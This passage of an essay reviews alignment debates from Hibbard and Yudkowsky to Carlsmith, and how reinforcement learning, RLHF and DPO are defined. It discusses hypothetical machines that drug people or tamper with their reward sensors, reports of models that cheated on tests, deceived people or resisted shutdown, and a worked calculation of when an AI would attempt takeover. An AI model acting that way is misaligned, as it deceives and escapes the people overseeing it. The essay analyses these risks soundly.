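| Cook a meal | The person would agree if asked, and will smile a little | 0.6 |
| Slip them the drug | The person would refuse if asked, but will beam afterwards | 0.9 |

The world model already includes the relevant fact that the person would refuse. But a machine that plans for the highest score will use this fact only to decide not to ask. A more accurate world model would make the machine better at hiding the drug without changing the 0.6 or the 0.9.

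The policy a machine learns can differ from both what people want and what the reward signal scores highly. A machine trained in a kitchen without drugs might learn to cook whatever people ask for and keep doing so when a drug becomes available, even though using the drug would score higher. It could equally have learned to do something worse than maximize the score.

Hibbard's 2012 argument is about the AI's world model, and he is very probably right about that. But his 2001 design needed the knowledge of what people want to be in the reward function, and a good world model doesn't put it there. When he went on to describe "an AI implementing an accurate model of human values", his use of "implementing" assumed that the knowledge would get from the world model into the reward function, without explaining how.

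Muehlhauser's argument also had a gap. He wrote that billions of possible goal systems would lead a superintelligence to wipe out humanity, and that getting the first one to maximize human values would be like making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. But the number of possible goals is weak evidence of which goals designers would produce, just as the number of possible concepts was weak evidence of which one a learner would choose.

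### The Golem Genie

Muehlhauser illustrated the problem with a "Golem Genie", an unstoppable being that demands a utility function and then enforces it forever. A utility function assigns a number to every possible future, and the genie makes that number as large as it can. If someone gives it a function that counts only pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible.

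Hibbard replied that this principle is a bad summary of human values, as any summary a person could write would be. He expected values to be like language. Linguists had spent generations writing rules of grammar, but programs built on those rules worked poorly, and programs that learned statistically from large amounts of real language did better. Muehlhauser agreed that written summaries fail, but said he hadn't seen Hibbard explain why the remaining problem was manageable. He added that a reinforcement learner couldn't be given such a goal, though he defined reinforcement learning more narrowly than Hibbard usually did.

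Hibbard admitted he had no proof of a solution and that he and Muehlhauser had different intuitions. Muehlhauser's came partly from philosophy. He thought nobody knew what "learn human values and maximize their satisfaction" means, let alone how to write it in code. Values might be whatever the brain's reward system encodes, or what people would endorse after reflection, and the two can conflict.

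### Would any reasonable utility function rule out extinction?

Hibbard conceded that people's preferences are inconsistent, change with experience and propaganda, and differ from person to person. But he thought every reasonable person regards human extinction as the worst possible outcome, so a utility function derived from people's values would give extinction the lowest possible score under a range of ways of combining those values. A machine with that function would therefore not take people apart to reuse their atoms.

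A little algebra shows how much of this is right. Suppose person *i* gives survival the value Sᵢ and extinction the value Eᵢ, and the machine gives that person's values a weight wᵢ, which is never negative. The machine's preference for survival is then

w₁(S₁ − E₁) + w₂(S₂ − E₂) + w₃(S₃ − E₃) + …

If everybody prefers survival, every bracket is positive, so the sum is positive whatever the weights, unless they are all zero. The machine then prefers that people survive, even if they disagree about everything else. Hibbard had something like this in mind when he wrote that the adequate solutions lie within the "convex hull" of people's conflicting values, meaning all the possible blends of them.

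Muehlhauser objected that most people think some fates are worse than death. In response, Hibbard changed "maximally negative" to "nearly maximal" and added that a powerful AI could cure or free suffering people. The objection is weaker than it seems, because a machine that maximizes expected utility can choose an option that carries some risk of the worst outcome. If a good future is worth +10, extinction −100 and permanent torment −120, the machine would prefer extinction only when keeping people alive carried more than about an 85% risk of torment.

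He also pointed out that some people do favor extinction if it can happen painlessly. The philosopher David Benatar argued in *Better Never to Have Been* that coming into existence is a harm, and people who care only about reducing suffering may reach a similar conclusion. Their brackets in the sum are negative. Everybody else will usually outweigh a few such people, but this depends on how the machine compares the strength of different people's feelings. One person at −2,000 outweighs ninety-nine people at +10. Hibbard answered that Benatar's view doesn't express human values, since natural selection made people want to survive and reproduce. Muehlhauser asked whether "human values" then excluded anything people conclude by reasoning, but Hibbard ended the dialogue without answering.

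Muehlhauser's best objection was that the machine has to identify humans correctly. He asked about infants born without most of their brain, people with heavily augmented minds, and minds copied into computers. The algebra covers every blend of the values people actually hold, but a machine's learned version of those values can contain an error that no person shares. In Yudkowsky's 2003 example, the machine classified mannequins as people, so it would not count a universe full of mannequins as extinction. Hibbard was probably right that people's values rule out extinction, but he still needed a reason to think that the utility function would capture those values accurately.

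Avoiding extinction also isn't enough. Muehlhauser listed futures in which people survive with lobotomies, in zoos, or lying on the ground attached to drips. Hibbard agreed that badly specified utility functions were a serious risk, but he worried more about an AI that solved Muehlhauser's technical problem but accurately learned the values of only a few rich and powerful people.

### The Maverick Nanny

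Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College, thought that scenarios like the Golem Genie contradict themselves. His main example in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) came from a *New Yorker* article by Gary Marcus. Marcus imagined an all-powerful computer that is programmed to maximize human pleasure and puts everybody on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. The machine is supposed to be so intelligent that nobody can stop it, yet also to believe that benevolence might mean forcing people into something violently against their will. Loosemore wrote that most of us would question the sanity of a person who suggested this.

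This repeats what Hibbard said about the smiley faces in 2006, but Loosemore also tried to identify the mistake behind such stories. He argued that they assume a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which the AI never doubts its conclusions. He thought a superintelligence would know that its concepts are imprecise, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it often has to cut a search short for lack of resources. Suppose the programmers tell the nanny that its reasoning can fail and that the drip is an example. Loosemore wrote that the scenario makes sense only if the nanny answers "I don't care." He thought no coherent system could know that it was fallible and act as if it wasn't. In a longer version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, he added that a machine which ignored so large an inconsistency had probably ignored others throughout its development, and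 so would never have become superintelligent.

The argument treats a mistaken prediction and a wrong goal as the same kind of error. If the nanny wrongly predicted that the drip would please people when it would in fact kill them, it would have good reason to heed a warning, because dead people would give it less of what it is trying to maximize. But the programmers' complaint is that they gave it the wrong goal. The nanny can recheck its reasoning and find no mistake, since the drip does maximize pleasure as the code defines it. The complaint is excellent evidence of what the programmers wanted, but the nanny's goal is to produce the most pleasure, and the complaint gives it no evidence about how to do that.

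A commenter on the longer version asked why a machine would replace the goal in its code with the one its makers meant, much as Yudkowsky had asked about the giant insect. Loosemore replied that this only repeated the standard view, and that his paper had already refuted it. But the paper's refutation depends on counting a design error as a kind of reasoning error, which the commenter was disputing. The difference between the two errors also explains how the nanny could have become so capable. A machine that ignores evidence about physics fails at everything it tries, while one that ignores its makers' intentions fails only by their standards. Its makers can still switch it off for that while it is weak.

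### Asking first

Loosemore had a better argument about what he called checking code, a part of the program that compares the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had agreed in 2011 that something of this kind was "an extremely good idea", but objected that a machine whose goal was to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might find it easier to rewire their brains than to fix the code. Loosemore asked why a machine that is supposed to check with people before it acts would rewire their brains before checking. In the longer version he accused Yudkowsky of quietly adding a rule that efficiency matters more than anything else.

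They were describing different designs. In the first, the machine tries to increase people's approval, and rewiring them is a good way to do that. In the second, the machine needs people's approval for every action, including rewiring them, and they will refuse. Loosemore was right that a designer doesn't have to choose the first design.

The second design isn't simple either, because the machine has to know who the programmers are, what counts as their approval, and how much to tell them. A machine could meet the requirement to ask by saying "May I make everybody happy?" without mentioning the drip. To ask honestly, it has to know which facts people would care about and be disposed to tell them, so knowing what people want is again not enough.

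Loosemore thought the frightening scenarios all assumed a "Canonical Logical AI", which represents the world in explicit logical statements and maximizes an explicit utility function. He also proposed an alternative architecture, "swarm relaxation", in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible, and no single constraint decides the outcome. The system's motives arise in the same way as its thoughts.

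Rough numbers can illustrate the idea, though Loosemore did not expect such a system to calculate with them explicitly. Suppose the promise of pleasure counts +10 in favor of the drip, while people's objections count −4, the loss of their friendships −4, the need for force −3 and the lack of any previous trial −3. A machine that considers only pleasure gets +10 and proceeds, while one that considers all five factors gets −4 and stops.

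This makes a single badly written goal less dangerous. But people's objections have to be among the constraints and carry enough weight, which the architecture doesn't guarantee. Loosemore pointed out that no logical AI had reached the human level, while there were about seven billion swarm relaxation systems, namely people. That is a good argument about which kind of system can be intelligent, but a weaker one about safety, since people do terrible things to each other with the same architecture.

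He even predicted that a logical AI would notice the flaw in its design and turn itself into a swarm relaxation system. But it would do this only if it regarded the gap between its goal and its makers' intentions as a flaw.

### The genie that knows

In an earlier version of his argument, Loosemore claimed that a machine too confused to tell human pleasure from a dopamine drip would be too confused about everything else to be dangerous. Rob Bensinger, a writer associated with Muehlhauser's institute, answered him in 2013, and the answer became a slogan, "the genie knows, but doesn't care". Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, points out that Bensinger was warning of a genie that pursues its goal too exactly, without caring what its makers meant. Readers sometimes take the slogan to mean nearly the opposite, that the genie neglects the goal it was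 given.

Bensinger argues that programmers write the goal into a "seed", an early and fairly weak AI that then improves itself, before they fully understand human values. Any mistakes in that goal keep steering the machine long after it has become clever enough to recognize them. Telling the seed to replace its original values with friendly ones once it understands friendliness has a similar problem, because programmers have to code that instruction using signs of friendliness that the seed can already recognize. If those signs are slightly off, the machine gives itself the wrong values.

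This fully answers the claim that a dangerous machine would be too intelligent to misunderstand us. It also answers Loosemore's 2014 charge of contradiction, because a machine can doubt all its beliefs without having a reason to replace its goal. It doesn't show that checking code must fail. Bensinger accepted that a machine programmed to care about its programmers' true intentions would be friendly, and argued only that writing such a program is about as hard as the original problem.

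He thought so mainly because a machine gets its goal first and its understanding later. If a machine could understand people well while it was still too weak to be dangerous, its makers could use that understanding when choosing the next machine's goal.

### What language models changed

Such machines existed by 2023. GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released that year, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what its users meant. Matthew Barnett argued that Yudkowsky, Bensinger and their colleague Nate Soares should therefore conclude that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend, was easier than they had thought. He said repeatedly that he was not accusing them of having expected AI to misunderstand human values.

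Barnett was writing about what they had called the value identification problem, which is to find an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. An AI that merely understands human values doesn't provide one, because it might lie or say nothing when asked. GPT-4, however, does answer, and about as well as an ordinary person. Barnett expected that people would soon be able to describe an outcome to a later model, ask whether it was good, and use the answers as an adequate "human value function". Getting a powerful machine to care about that function would remain a separate problem. In the kitchen machine example, he claimed that the knowledge had come out of the world model in a form that a reward function could use.

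Barnett collected evidence that his opponents had once considered this difficult. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the next year, he used the example of Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. In 2010, Yudkowsky approved of someone's remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English."

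The replies were mostly about the policy. Soares said he had long thought that most of the problem was pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, and that choosing the target was the smaller part. He recalled that in the older arguments everybody assumed an AI could read Wikipedia, observe some humans and work out what they value, and "the hard bit is in making it care". Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it matched humans in general science, and he called this an update to some of their models.

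Yudkowsky objected to how people read his older work. In 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay in which you ask a genie to get your mother out of a burning building and it may do so by killing her. One reviewer of Barnett's post took the note to mean that the essay was only about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that reproduces all of a person's judgments. The reviewer didn't believe the essay had been only about that.

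GPT-4 matters even on the narrow reading, because a very long program can be easy to get if nobody has to write it by hand. Barnett concluded that the complexity of value shows only that machines must learn values instead of having programmers write them down. Hibbard made much the same point in 2012 with his example of the linguists, and language models have supported him on it.

Barnett was right that his opponents had described two difficulties, and Bensinger's account of the seed is clear evidence of this. But a function that agrees with people on ordinary questions may still be unsafe to maximize. Hibbard's recognizer had the same problem, since good average accuracy is not enough when a machine searches for whatever scores highest. Barnett anticipated the demand for better-than-human judgment and called it inconsistent with Yudkowsky's essay, which required only the judgments already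 in an ordinary brain. That is a fair reading of the essay, but it doesn't make the function safer to maximize.

A year later Barnett regretted his wording and restated the point in terms of behavior. He wrote that people around 2015 worried that an AI would pursue a slightly wrong goal to its literal extreme, whereas language models usually carry out instructions as the user intended. This is a claim about the policy, so it responds to Soares more directly than the original post did. But the evidence for it comes from models that were not capable of taking over the world.

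### How human do the motives have to be?

The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* hardly depends on whether anyone can write down human values. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith criticized it in the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic. As Carlsmith reconstructs the argument, today's training methods leave an AI with many strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training, and "at least one is likely to be open-ended", meaning that more matter and energy would always satisfy it slightly better. A superintelligence with such a drive would take the resources that people need to live, even if it understood what they want. A perfect reward function might not prevent this, because the AI could have learned to pursue something else.

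Mindplex's *An extropian festival* describes a panel discussion in which Yudkowsky also argued that nobody can inspect how language models work, and that a superintelligence built by the same black-box methods would inevitably lead to human extinction. Other panelists replied that language models may only be tools for building a different kind of AI.

Carlsmith's first answer reverses Bensinger's order of events. Language models begin by learning from an enormous amount of human writing, so they have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness long before they reach their final form. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to natural selection, which produced humans who use contraception instead of humans devoted to spreading their genes. Carlsmith argues that evolution could not have made humans want genetic fitness, because until recently they had no concept of it. He accepts that an AI can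 have a concept without being motivated by it, and claims only that having the concept early makes the motive more likely.

He also thinks that pessimists use evidence selectively when they count bad behavior in unfamiliar situations but ignore good behavior. Existing models have deceived people and resisted being shut down, but mostly for goals that people can recognize, such as finishing a task or being helpful. He hasn't yet seen a convincing case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a truly alien goal, though he warns that this could change quickly. He still finds it quite plausible that these systems have strange underlying motives.

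Carlsmith's more important argument is that strange motives may be safe enough. Yudkowsky distinguishes a "sovereign" AI, whose values are so good that people could let it run the future without correction, from a "corrigible" one, which has imperfect values but still doesn't kill everybody and take over. Carlsmith agrees that a sovereign AI would need almost exactly the right values, but he doesn't want anybody to build one. He wants AI that follows instructions safely, and he thinks this depends mainly on its attitude to its own actions.

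Suppose an AI can tell one lie now to avoid telling five later. If its goal is to tell as few lies as possible, it lies now, but if its goal is only to avoid lying in its next action, it tells the truth now, even though it will end up telling more lies. Obedience works the same way. An AI that tries to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't follow instructions afterwards. One that asks only whether its next action follows the instructions will let people switch it off. Loosemore's checking code needed the same distinction between a condition each action must meet and a quantity to maximize.

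But people also want AI to achieve long-term results, such as making money, and rules get in the way of results. An AI that is forbidden to lie can look for a way to seize power without lying, and if many ways exist, a list of forbidden actions is unlikely to cover them all. This is usually called the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. Carlsmith considers it serious, and his response is to also restrict the AI's opportunities from outside, so that safety doesn't depend on its motives alone.

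He also rejects the assumption that an AI with any ambition at all will try to take over. It may be reluctant to do so, and it may fear what happens if it fails. Suppose that success is worth 5 to the AI, failure costs it 20, and its reluctance to go rogue costs it 3 either way. With a probability of success *p*, an attempt is worthwhile only if

5p − 20(1 − p) − 3 > 0

which means that *p* has to be above 0.92. If failure and reluctance cost nothing, any chance of success is enough. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume something close to this, because they imagine an AI so dominant that taking over is practically free.

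The assumption looks too strong for AI of intermediate ability, which is what Carlsmith mainly has in mind, but it is more reasonable for a superintelligence. As *p* approaches 1, the fear of failure disappears, and the AI in this example attempts the takeover because its ambition is worth 5 and its reluctance only 3. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Carlsmith that corrigible AI is the better aim for now, but they expect attempts to build it to fail. Carlsmith is more hopeful, though he shares their alarm at having to rely on the reluctance of machines that are smarter than people and have alien motives.

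## What counts as reinforcement learning?

Part of the dispute is about what to call reinforcement learning. In 2012, Muehlhauser told Hibbard that nobody could build a friendly AI from a reinforcement learner, and added that he was using the term in its traditional, narrower sense. Hibbard usually meant something much wider. Loosemore, who thought reinforcement learning could never produce an intelligent machine, meant something narrower than either of them.

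### A problem or a method?

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, define reinforcement learning as learning what to do to maximize a numerical reward signal. The learner has to try actions to discover which bring the most reward. Sutton and Barto note that people use the same name for a problem, the methods that solve it and the field that studies both, which causes a lot of confusion. They count any method well suited to the problem as a reinforcement learning method.

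Programs can learn tic-tac-toe by very different methods. One program keeps a table of its estimated chance of winning from every position, and after a move it shifts the estimate for the old position toward the estimate for the new one. Another plays hundreds of games with each of several fixed strategies, counts the wins, and then makes small variations of the strategies that won most. It ignores what happened during the games, and even gives credit to moves it never played. Sutton and Barto leave evolutionary methods like the second out of their book, although these methods solve the same problem.

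Hibbard's definition covers both programs. In his last email of June 2006, he called reinforcement learning a "formal problem statement or paradigm" that many algorithms can solve, including ones nobody has discovered yet. Anyone trying to prove that it can't produce intelligence would have to find a fault in the problem itself. He cited Eric Baum, an AI researcher whose book *What Is Thought?* (2004) uses the phrase "formal context" in the same way.

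His examples were evolution, where survival and reproduction reinforce genetic mutations, and the scientific method, where successful predictions reinforce theories. Evolution fits fairly well, since it resembles the program that varies its winning strategies. But nothing in evolution obviously corresponds to the agent, which is supposed to have a goal and choose actions to reach it. *Re-biologizing RL* (2025), which uses evolution to rethink several of the field's assumptions, argues that evolutionary ideas alone can't supply the formal account of agency that reinforcement learning still lacks. Science fits less well. If a theory predicts 35 degrees and the thermometer reads 40, the scientist learns the right answer as well as that the theory did badly, which is closer to learning from a labeled example.

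Yudkowsky was wary of such a wide definition. In the 12 June message that Hibbard was answering, Yudkowsky predicted that if he named anything reinforcement learning lacked, Hibbard would claim it had been part of the framework all along.

This worry is reasonable because, for any machine, we can write a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the machine was going to do anyway and 0 for anything else. The machine then maximizes its reward perfectly, even if it is a thermostat or a rock. If Hibbard can choose both the algorithm and the reward after seeing the behavior, his claim that brains are reinforcement learners is compatible with any behavior. To say something about brains, he has to identify the reward independently of the behavior and show that it changes what the brain does.

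Hibbard did try. His 2004 paper cites studies that found known reinforcement learning algorithms in the neural behavior of mammals. It proposes building a brain from many learning processes, each with its own inputs, outputs and reward. One process might turn raw images into a three-dimensional map, rewarded for correctly predicting what the eyes will see as the body moves. Other processes could use the map to satisfy physical needs. The paper also describes a different kind of learning, in which the brain quickly memorizes an experience, and recommends adding "processes that remember" to the ones that learn by reinforcement. So Yudkowsky's prediction was not entirely fair, because Hibbard had already left one part of intelligence outside reinforcement learning.

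Hibbard was less consistent when he suggested that Yudkowsky's plans didn't fit the framework. Yudkowsky wanted to prove that an AI would never violate certain conditions. Hibbard thought this was hard to reconcile with reinforcement learning, since effective algorithms use methods such as mutations and "inspired, crazy ideas". But if reinforcement learning allows any algorithm that solves the problem, it should also allow a cautious one that comes with proofs.

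Yudkowsky and Hibbard even disagreed about what Baum thought. Yudkowsky said that Baum's thesis was Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Hibbard answered by quoting page 29 of Baum's book, which describes animals as "essentially reinforcement learners with an innate, programmed-in reward system". Both readings had some support in the book. According to the course page for *COMP 150 ECP*, a Tufts University course on the book, two chapter titles mention Occam's razor and another is "Reinforcement Learning", while the main thesis is that thought exploits the compact structure of the world.

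These ideas are compatible. A creature's rewards determine what it learns to pursue, and its preference for simple explanations determines how it generalizes from the cases it has seen. Hibbard cited Baum on rewards, but his dispute with Yudkowsky over smiley faces was mostly about how a machine generalizes.

### Where the reward comes from

In Muehlhauser's narrower sense, a reinforcement learner receives reward from its environment, much as it receives images and sounds, and tries to get as much reward as possible. He relied on Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), which argued that a reinforcement learner's goal is always to maximize its rewards. Because people have other goals, Dewey expected such machines to work against them often. He instead proposed "value learners", which start out uncertain about what is valuable and treat their observations as evidence about it.

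Hibbard had conceded, in the message that Muehlhauser was answering, that he had informally used "reinforcement learning" for any agent that tries to maximize the discounted sum of its future utility. In his mathematical papers, he said, he tried to follow the standard usage. The difference is easy to write down:

Narrow sense: maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Wide sense: maximize the expected value of u(h₀) + γu(h₁) + γ²u(h₂) + …

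Each r is a number the agent receives from outside. Each h is the history of everything the agent has observed and done up to that step, and u is the agent's own function for scoring that history. The wide sense includes the narrow one, because u can return just the latest reward.

Suppose the kitchen machine can either feed a hungry person or hold a photograph of a smile in front of the camera that supplies its reward. A reinforcement learner in the narrow sense tries to maximize only the number from the camera, so it may choose the photograph. One in the wide sense could have a utility function that uses the whole history, including picking up the photograph, to estimate whether the person has eaten. That utility function could still be wrong, for example by counting mannequins as people.

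Hibbard and Muehlhauser therefore disagreed less than they seemed to. Hibbard agreed that reinforcement learning in the narrow sense had serious problems and cited Dewey's paper as a demonstration of them. He thought rewards sent from the environment were a poor model of how real agents work out what they value. The two still disagreed about how hard it would be to get a good utility function from human values.

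The word "environment" is also ambiguous. Sutton and Barto draw its boundary according to what the agent can control, so a robot's reward circuit belongs to the environment even if it is inside the robot. The agent may know exactly how the circuit works, but it must not be able to change the reward at will. By this rule, the hard-wired recognizer in Hibbard's 2001 design is part of the environment, and the machine is a reinforcement learner even in the narrow sense, but only as long as it cannot control the recognizer.

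### Can one number stand for a goal?

Both senses assume that a single number can represent what an agent is trying to achieve. Sutton stated this in 2004 as the "reward hypothesis", that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a number the agent receives. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, whether the hypothesis is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means.

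In 2021, David Abel and colleagues made part of the question precise by proving that a reward function that depends only on the current situation and action cannot express some requirements. Suppose the kitchen machine should serve fish at exactly one of the day's two meals, either lunch or supper. Let F₁ and M₁ be the rewards for fish and meat at lunch, and F₂ and M₂ the rewards at supper.

| Plan | Total reward | Acceptable? |
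|---|---|---|
| Fish, then meat | F₁ + M₂ | Yes |
| Meat, then fish | M₁ + F₂ | Yes |
| Fish twice | F₁ + F₂ | No |
| Meat twice | M₁ + M₂ | No |

Both acceptable plans should have a higher total reward than either unacceptable one. But the two acceptable totals add up to F₁ + M₁ + F₂ + M₂, and so do the two unacceptable totals, which means no choice of rewards will work. In this case the designer can solve the problem by including what the machine served at lunch in its situation at supper, and then rewarding it for serving something different.

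*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) specifies exactly what conditions a person's goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. Some of these conditions are familiar from expected utility theory. For example, the person must be able to compare any two outcomes and must be willing to accept a small enough risk of any harm in exchange for any good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that people's goals don't always meet such conditions.

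Someone may be unable to rank a career in music against a career in medicine, and still be unable to rank them after the hospital offers slightly more money. Assigning a number to each career can't represent this. If the numbers were equal, the extra money would break the tie, and if they weren't, one career already ranked higher. Someone may also believe that no improvement in a meal justifies any risk of death. If a machine's reward is +1 for a better meal and −1,000,000 for a death, it will serve the better meal whenever the added risk is below about one in a million. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never removes it. However, people who hold this belief probably still drive to restaurants, accepting a small risk of death for a better meal.

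In *Reward is enough* (2021), Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup made the bolder claim that intelligence and all its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximization of reward". A squirrel that seeks food, for instance, has to see, move, remember where it buried its nuts and plan for the winter. Hibbard believed something similar, so his view had distinguished support. But the claim is about where abilities come from, and even if it is true, it doesn't identify a reward that would make a machine friendly.

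*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes the use of a single number as the reward. Silver and colleagues had written that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, but a weighted combination can rule out options that people might reasonably prefer. Suppose a machine can give one person 10 units of happiness and another person none, do the reverse, or give each person 4. If it weights the first person's happiness by w and the second's by 1 − w, the equal split scores 4 and at least one of the unequal options scores 5 or more, so no choice of w will make the machine choose the equal split.

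A machine that scored each option by the happiness of the worse-off person would choose the equal split, with a score of 4 against 0, while still maximizing a single number. So the example is a good argument against weighted sums but a weaker one against scalar rewards in general. It also shows that much of the moral decision lies in choosing the formula, which is why Hibbard kept revising his.

### Loosemore's rat

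Loosemore took his definition from the behaviorists, psychologists who tried to explain behavior without referring to thought. In *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, he describes their experiments with a rat, a lever and a food dispenser. The rat happens to press the lever, food arrives, and the connection between pressing and food grows stronger. Loosemore stresses that this explanation assumes the rat doesn't think. If the rat analyzed its situation and made a plan, the plan, rather than the connection, would explain most of what it did.

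He then considers someone solving an equation in a library. The person could jump on the table and sing, or go home for a sandwich, but instead applies the right rule of calculus. It is hard to believe that they once tried this rule on the same equation at random and enjoyed the result. Loosemore writes that behaviorists handled such cases by adding machinery to the basic mechanism, until the additions accounted for all of the behavior and psychologists gave up on the theory. He accepts that reinforcement learning works in small circuits with clear rewards, but denies that it could control a whole mind, where rewards are hard to find and plans can last for years.

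A commenter objected that Sutton and Barto's definition puts no limit on how intelligently a reinforcement learner can plan. Loosemore replied that such planning was the extra machinery again. He asked why the maximization of one number should make the final decision if thousands of components already cooperate to choose a plan. Yudkowsky had made much the same complaint to Hibbard, that the framework could be credited with whatever makes the machine intelligent.

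Loosemore also claimed that the resources reinforcement learning needs grow exponentially with the difficulty of the task. He gave examples but no calculation.

| Task | Computing power Loosemore expected it to need |
|---|---|
| Balance a stick | An Arduino, a small hobbyist's computer |
| Control a model helicopter | A PC |
| Play Go or Atari games | Tens of thousands of processor cores |
| Run an artificial rat in the real world | More than all the processing power on Earth |
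| Cook a meal | All the computing power in the local galactic cluster |
| Be as smart as Winnie the Pooh | Every molecule in the universe |

The last line is clearly wrong. Companies used reinforcement learning to train the leading language models of 2025 and 2026, which write working software and solve hard mathematical problems. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the reinforcement learning for its model R1-Zero (2025) took about 198 hours on 512 processors. The lines about the rat and the meal are harder to judge from language models, since a model that can explain a recipe can't necessarily cook it.

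His point about extra machinery has proved more accurate. Before R1-Zero received any rewards, DeepSeek had trained the underlying model to predict an enormous amount of text. That training took about 2.8 million processor-hours, compared with about 100,000 for the reinforcement learning. A program that started by choosing words at random would almost never produce a correct solution, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. Other companies have since put more computing into reinforcement learning. xAI says Grok 4 (2025) used about as much for reinforcement learning as for the earlier training.

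But the reward can still be useful. R1-Zero's score on a mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70% during reinforcement learning. The reward changes such a model during training, and the changed model then produces the words. It doesn't choose them by calculating which ones will bring the most reward, as in the final decision that Loosemore found absurd.

Loosemore also used his definition to argue that nobody needs to fear reinforcement learners. He accepted that a crude one might tamper with its own reward sensor, but thought such a machine could never become intelligent. One that took account of rewards "in a flexible and subtle way" might, but he thought it would be almost trivial to give it checks and balances. He compared it to teenagers told to take out the trash, who could decide that "trash" means whatever is in the bedroom wastebasket but eventually learn that such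 tricks get them into trouble.

Language models don't fit neatly into either category. They are sophisticated, but a simple number still shapes them, and researchers have caught some of them cheating on the tests that produce it. The teenagers also learn because somebody notices the full trash can and has the authority to complain. People supervising a machine more capable than they are may fail to notice its misbehavior or lack the authority to correct it.

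Another commenter doubted that the architecture mattered much. They said a machine governed by a congress of competing parts instead of a reward could still cheat by creating more members who were delighted with everything it did.

### Is training on human approval reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, rewards a language model with scores from a network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote in August 2024 that it is "just barely RL". He compared it with AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, which was rewarded for winning. He imagined training a Go program with RLHF instead. People would choose the board position they preferred from each pair, a network would learn to predict their choices, and the program would look for positions that the network scored highly.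 Karpathy thought the program would learn to exploit the network's mistakes rather than to win.

This complaint is about the quality of the reward. RLHF meets the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, since the model tries answers and learns from the score each one receives. It is a simple case, because the model usually gets a single score for a whole answer and gains little by planning beyond that answer. If using a learned judge disqualified a method, Hibbard's 2001 proposal wouldn't be reinforcement learning either. Karpathy's Go program has the same weakness that Yudkowsky found in that proposal.

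Direct preference optimization, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is harder to classify. It uses no separate reward network, and the model doesn't have to try out answers during training. People compare pairs of existing answers, and the training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. This looks like supervised learning, but Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the problem that RLHF tries to solve, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from the original model. The best solution to that problem has a known form:

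new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

β controls how strongly training holds the model to its old behavior. Suppose two answers were equally likely before training, and one has a reward that is higher by 1. At β = 1, the higher-reward answer becomes e (about 2.72) times as likely as the other, a split of 73% to 27% between the two. At β = 0.5, the split is 88% to 12%. Direct preference optimization uses the formula in reverse. It treats the change in an answer's probability as a measure of its reward and adjusts the probabilities until these implied rewards agree with people's comparisons.

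This method counts as reinforcement learning if the term means a problem that any algorithm may solve, as Hibbard thought, but not if it requires trial and error. The name makes little difference to whether the resulting model is friendly, because both methods depend on people's comparisons, and the model can learn the same mistakes from them.

Sutton raised a more basic objection in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that language models learn to imitate people, and that predicting the next word isn't a real goal because it has no effect on the world. He wanted machines that learn continually from the results of their own actions, and he doubted that language models were a good starting point for building them. His objection makes it harder to count the success of language models as evidence for *Reward is enough*. Rewards have greatly improved models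 that had already learned from human writing, but this doesn't show that rewards alone could have produced the models' abilities.

### Which disagreements are real?

Hibbard and Loosemore agreed that an intelligent machine needs a detailed model of the world and the ability to plan. Hibbard counted both as part of reinforcement learning, while Loosemore called them extra machinery. Their real disagreement was about whether a single measure of good and bad should govern the whole system. Yudkowsky's disagreement is harder to identify. He said that reinforcement learning was inadequate for intelligence, but in the 2006 exchange he never explained what he meant by the term or what was missing.

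| Who, and what they count as reinforcement learning | Is it enough for intelligence? | Must it be unfriendly? | Disagreement with Hibbard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hibbard: maximizing any discounted measure of good and bad outcomes, by any algorithm | Yes, though a brain also needs processes that remember | No, if the measure is long-term human happiness | |
| Yudkowsky: something narrower, which he didn't define | No | Hibbard's version would be | Unclear about intelligence, real about friendliness |
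| Muehlhauser and Dewey: maximizing rewards that arrive from the environment | Not the point in dispute | Muehlhauser says nobody can make it friendly; Dewey says it will often work against people | Mostly verbal about rewards, real about how hard human values are to capture |
| Loosemore: strengthening links between actions and rewards | No | It could be dangerous if it were intelligent, but it can't be | Verbal about planning, real about control by a single number |
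| Sutton and Barto: learning by interaction to maximize a numerical reward | Sutton says yes, with Silver and colleagues | The definition leaves this open | Little about intelligence |

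## What would an agent do if it could change the source of its reward?

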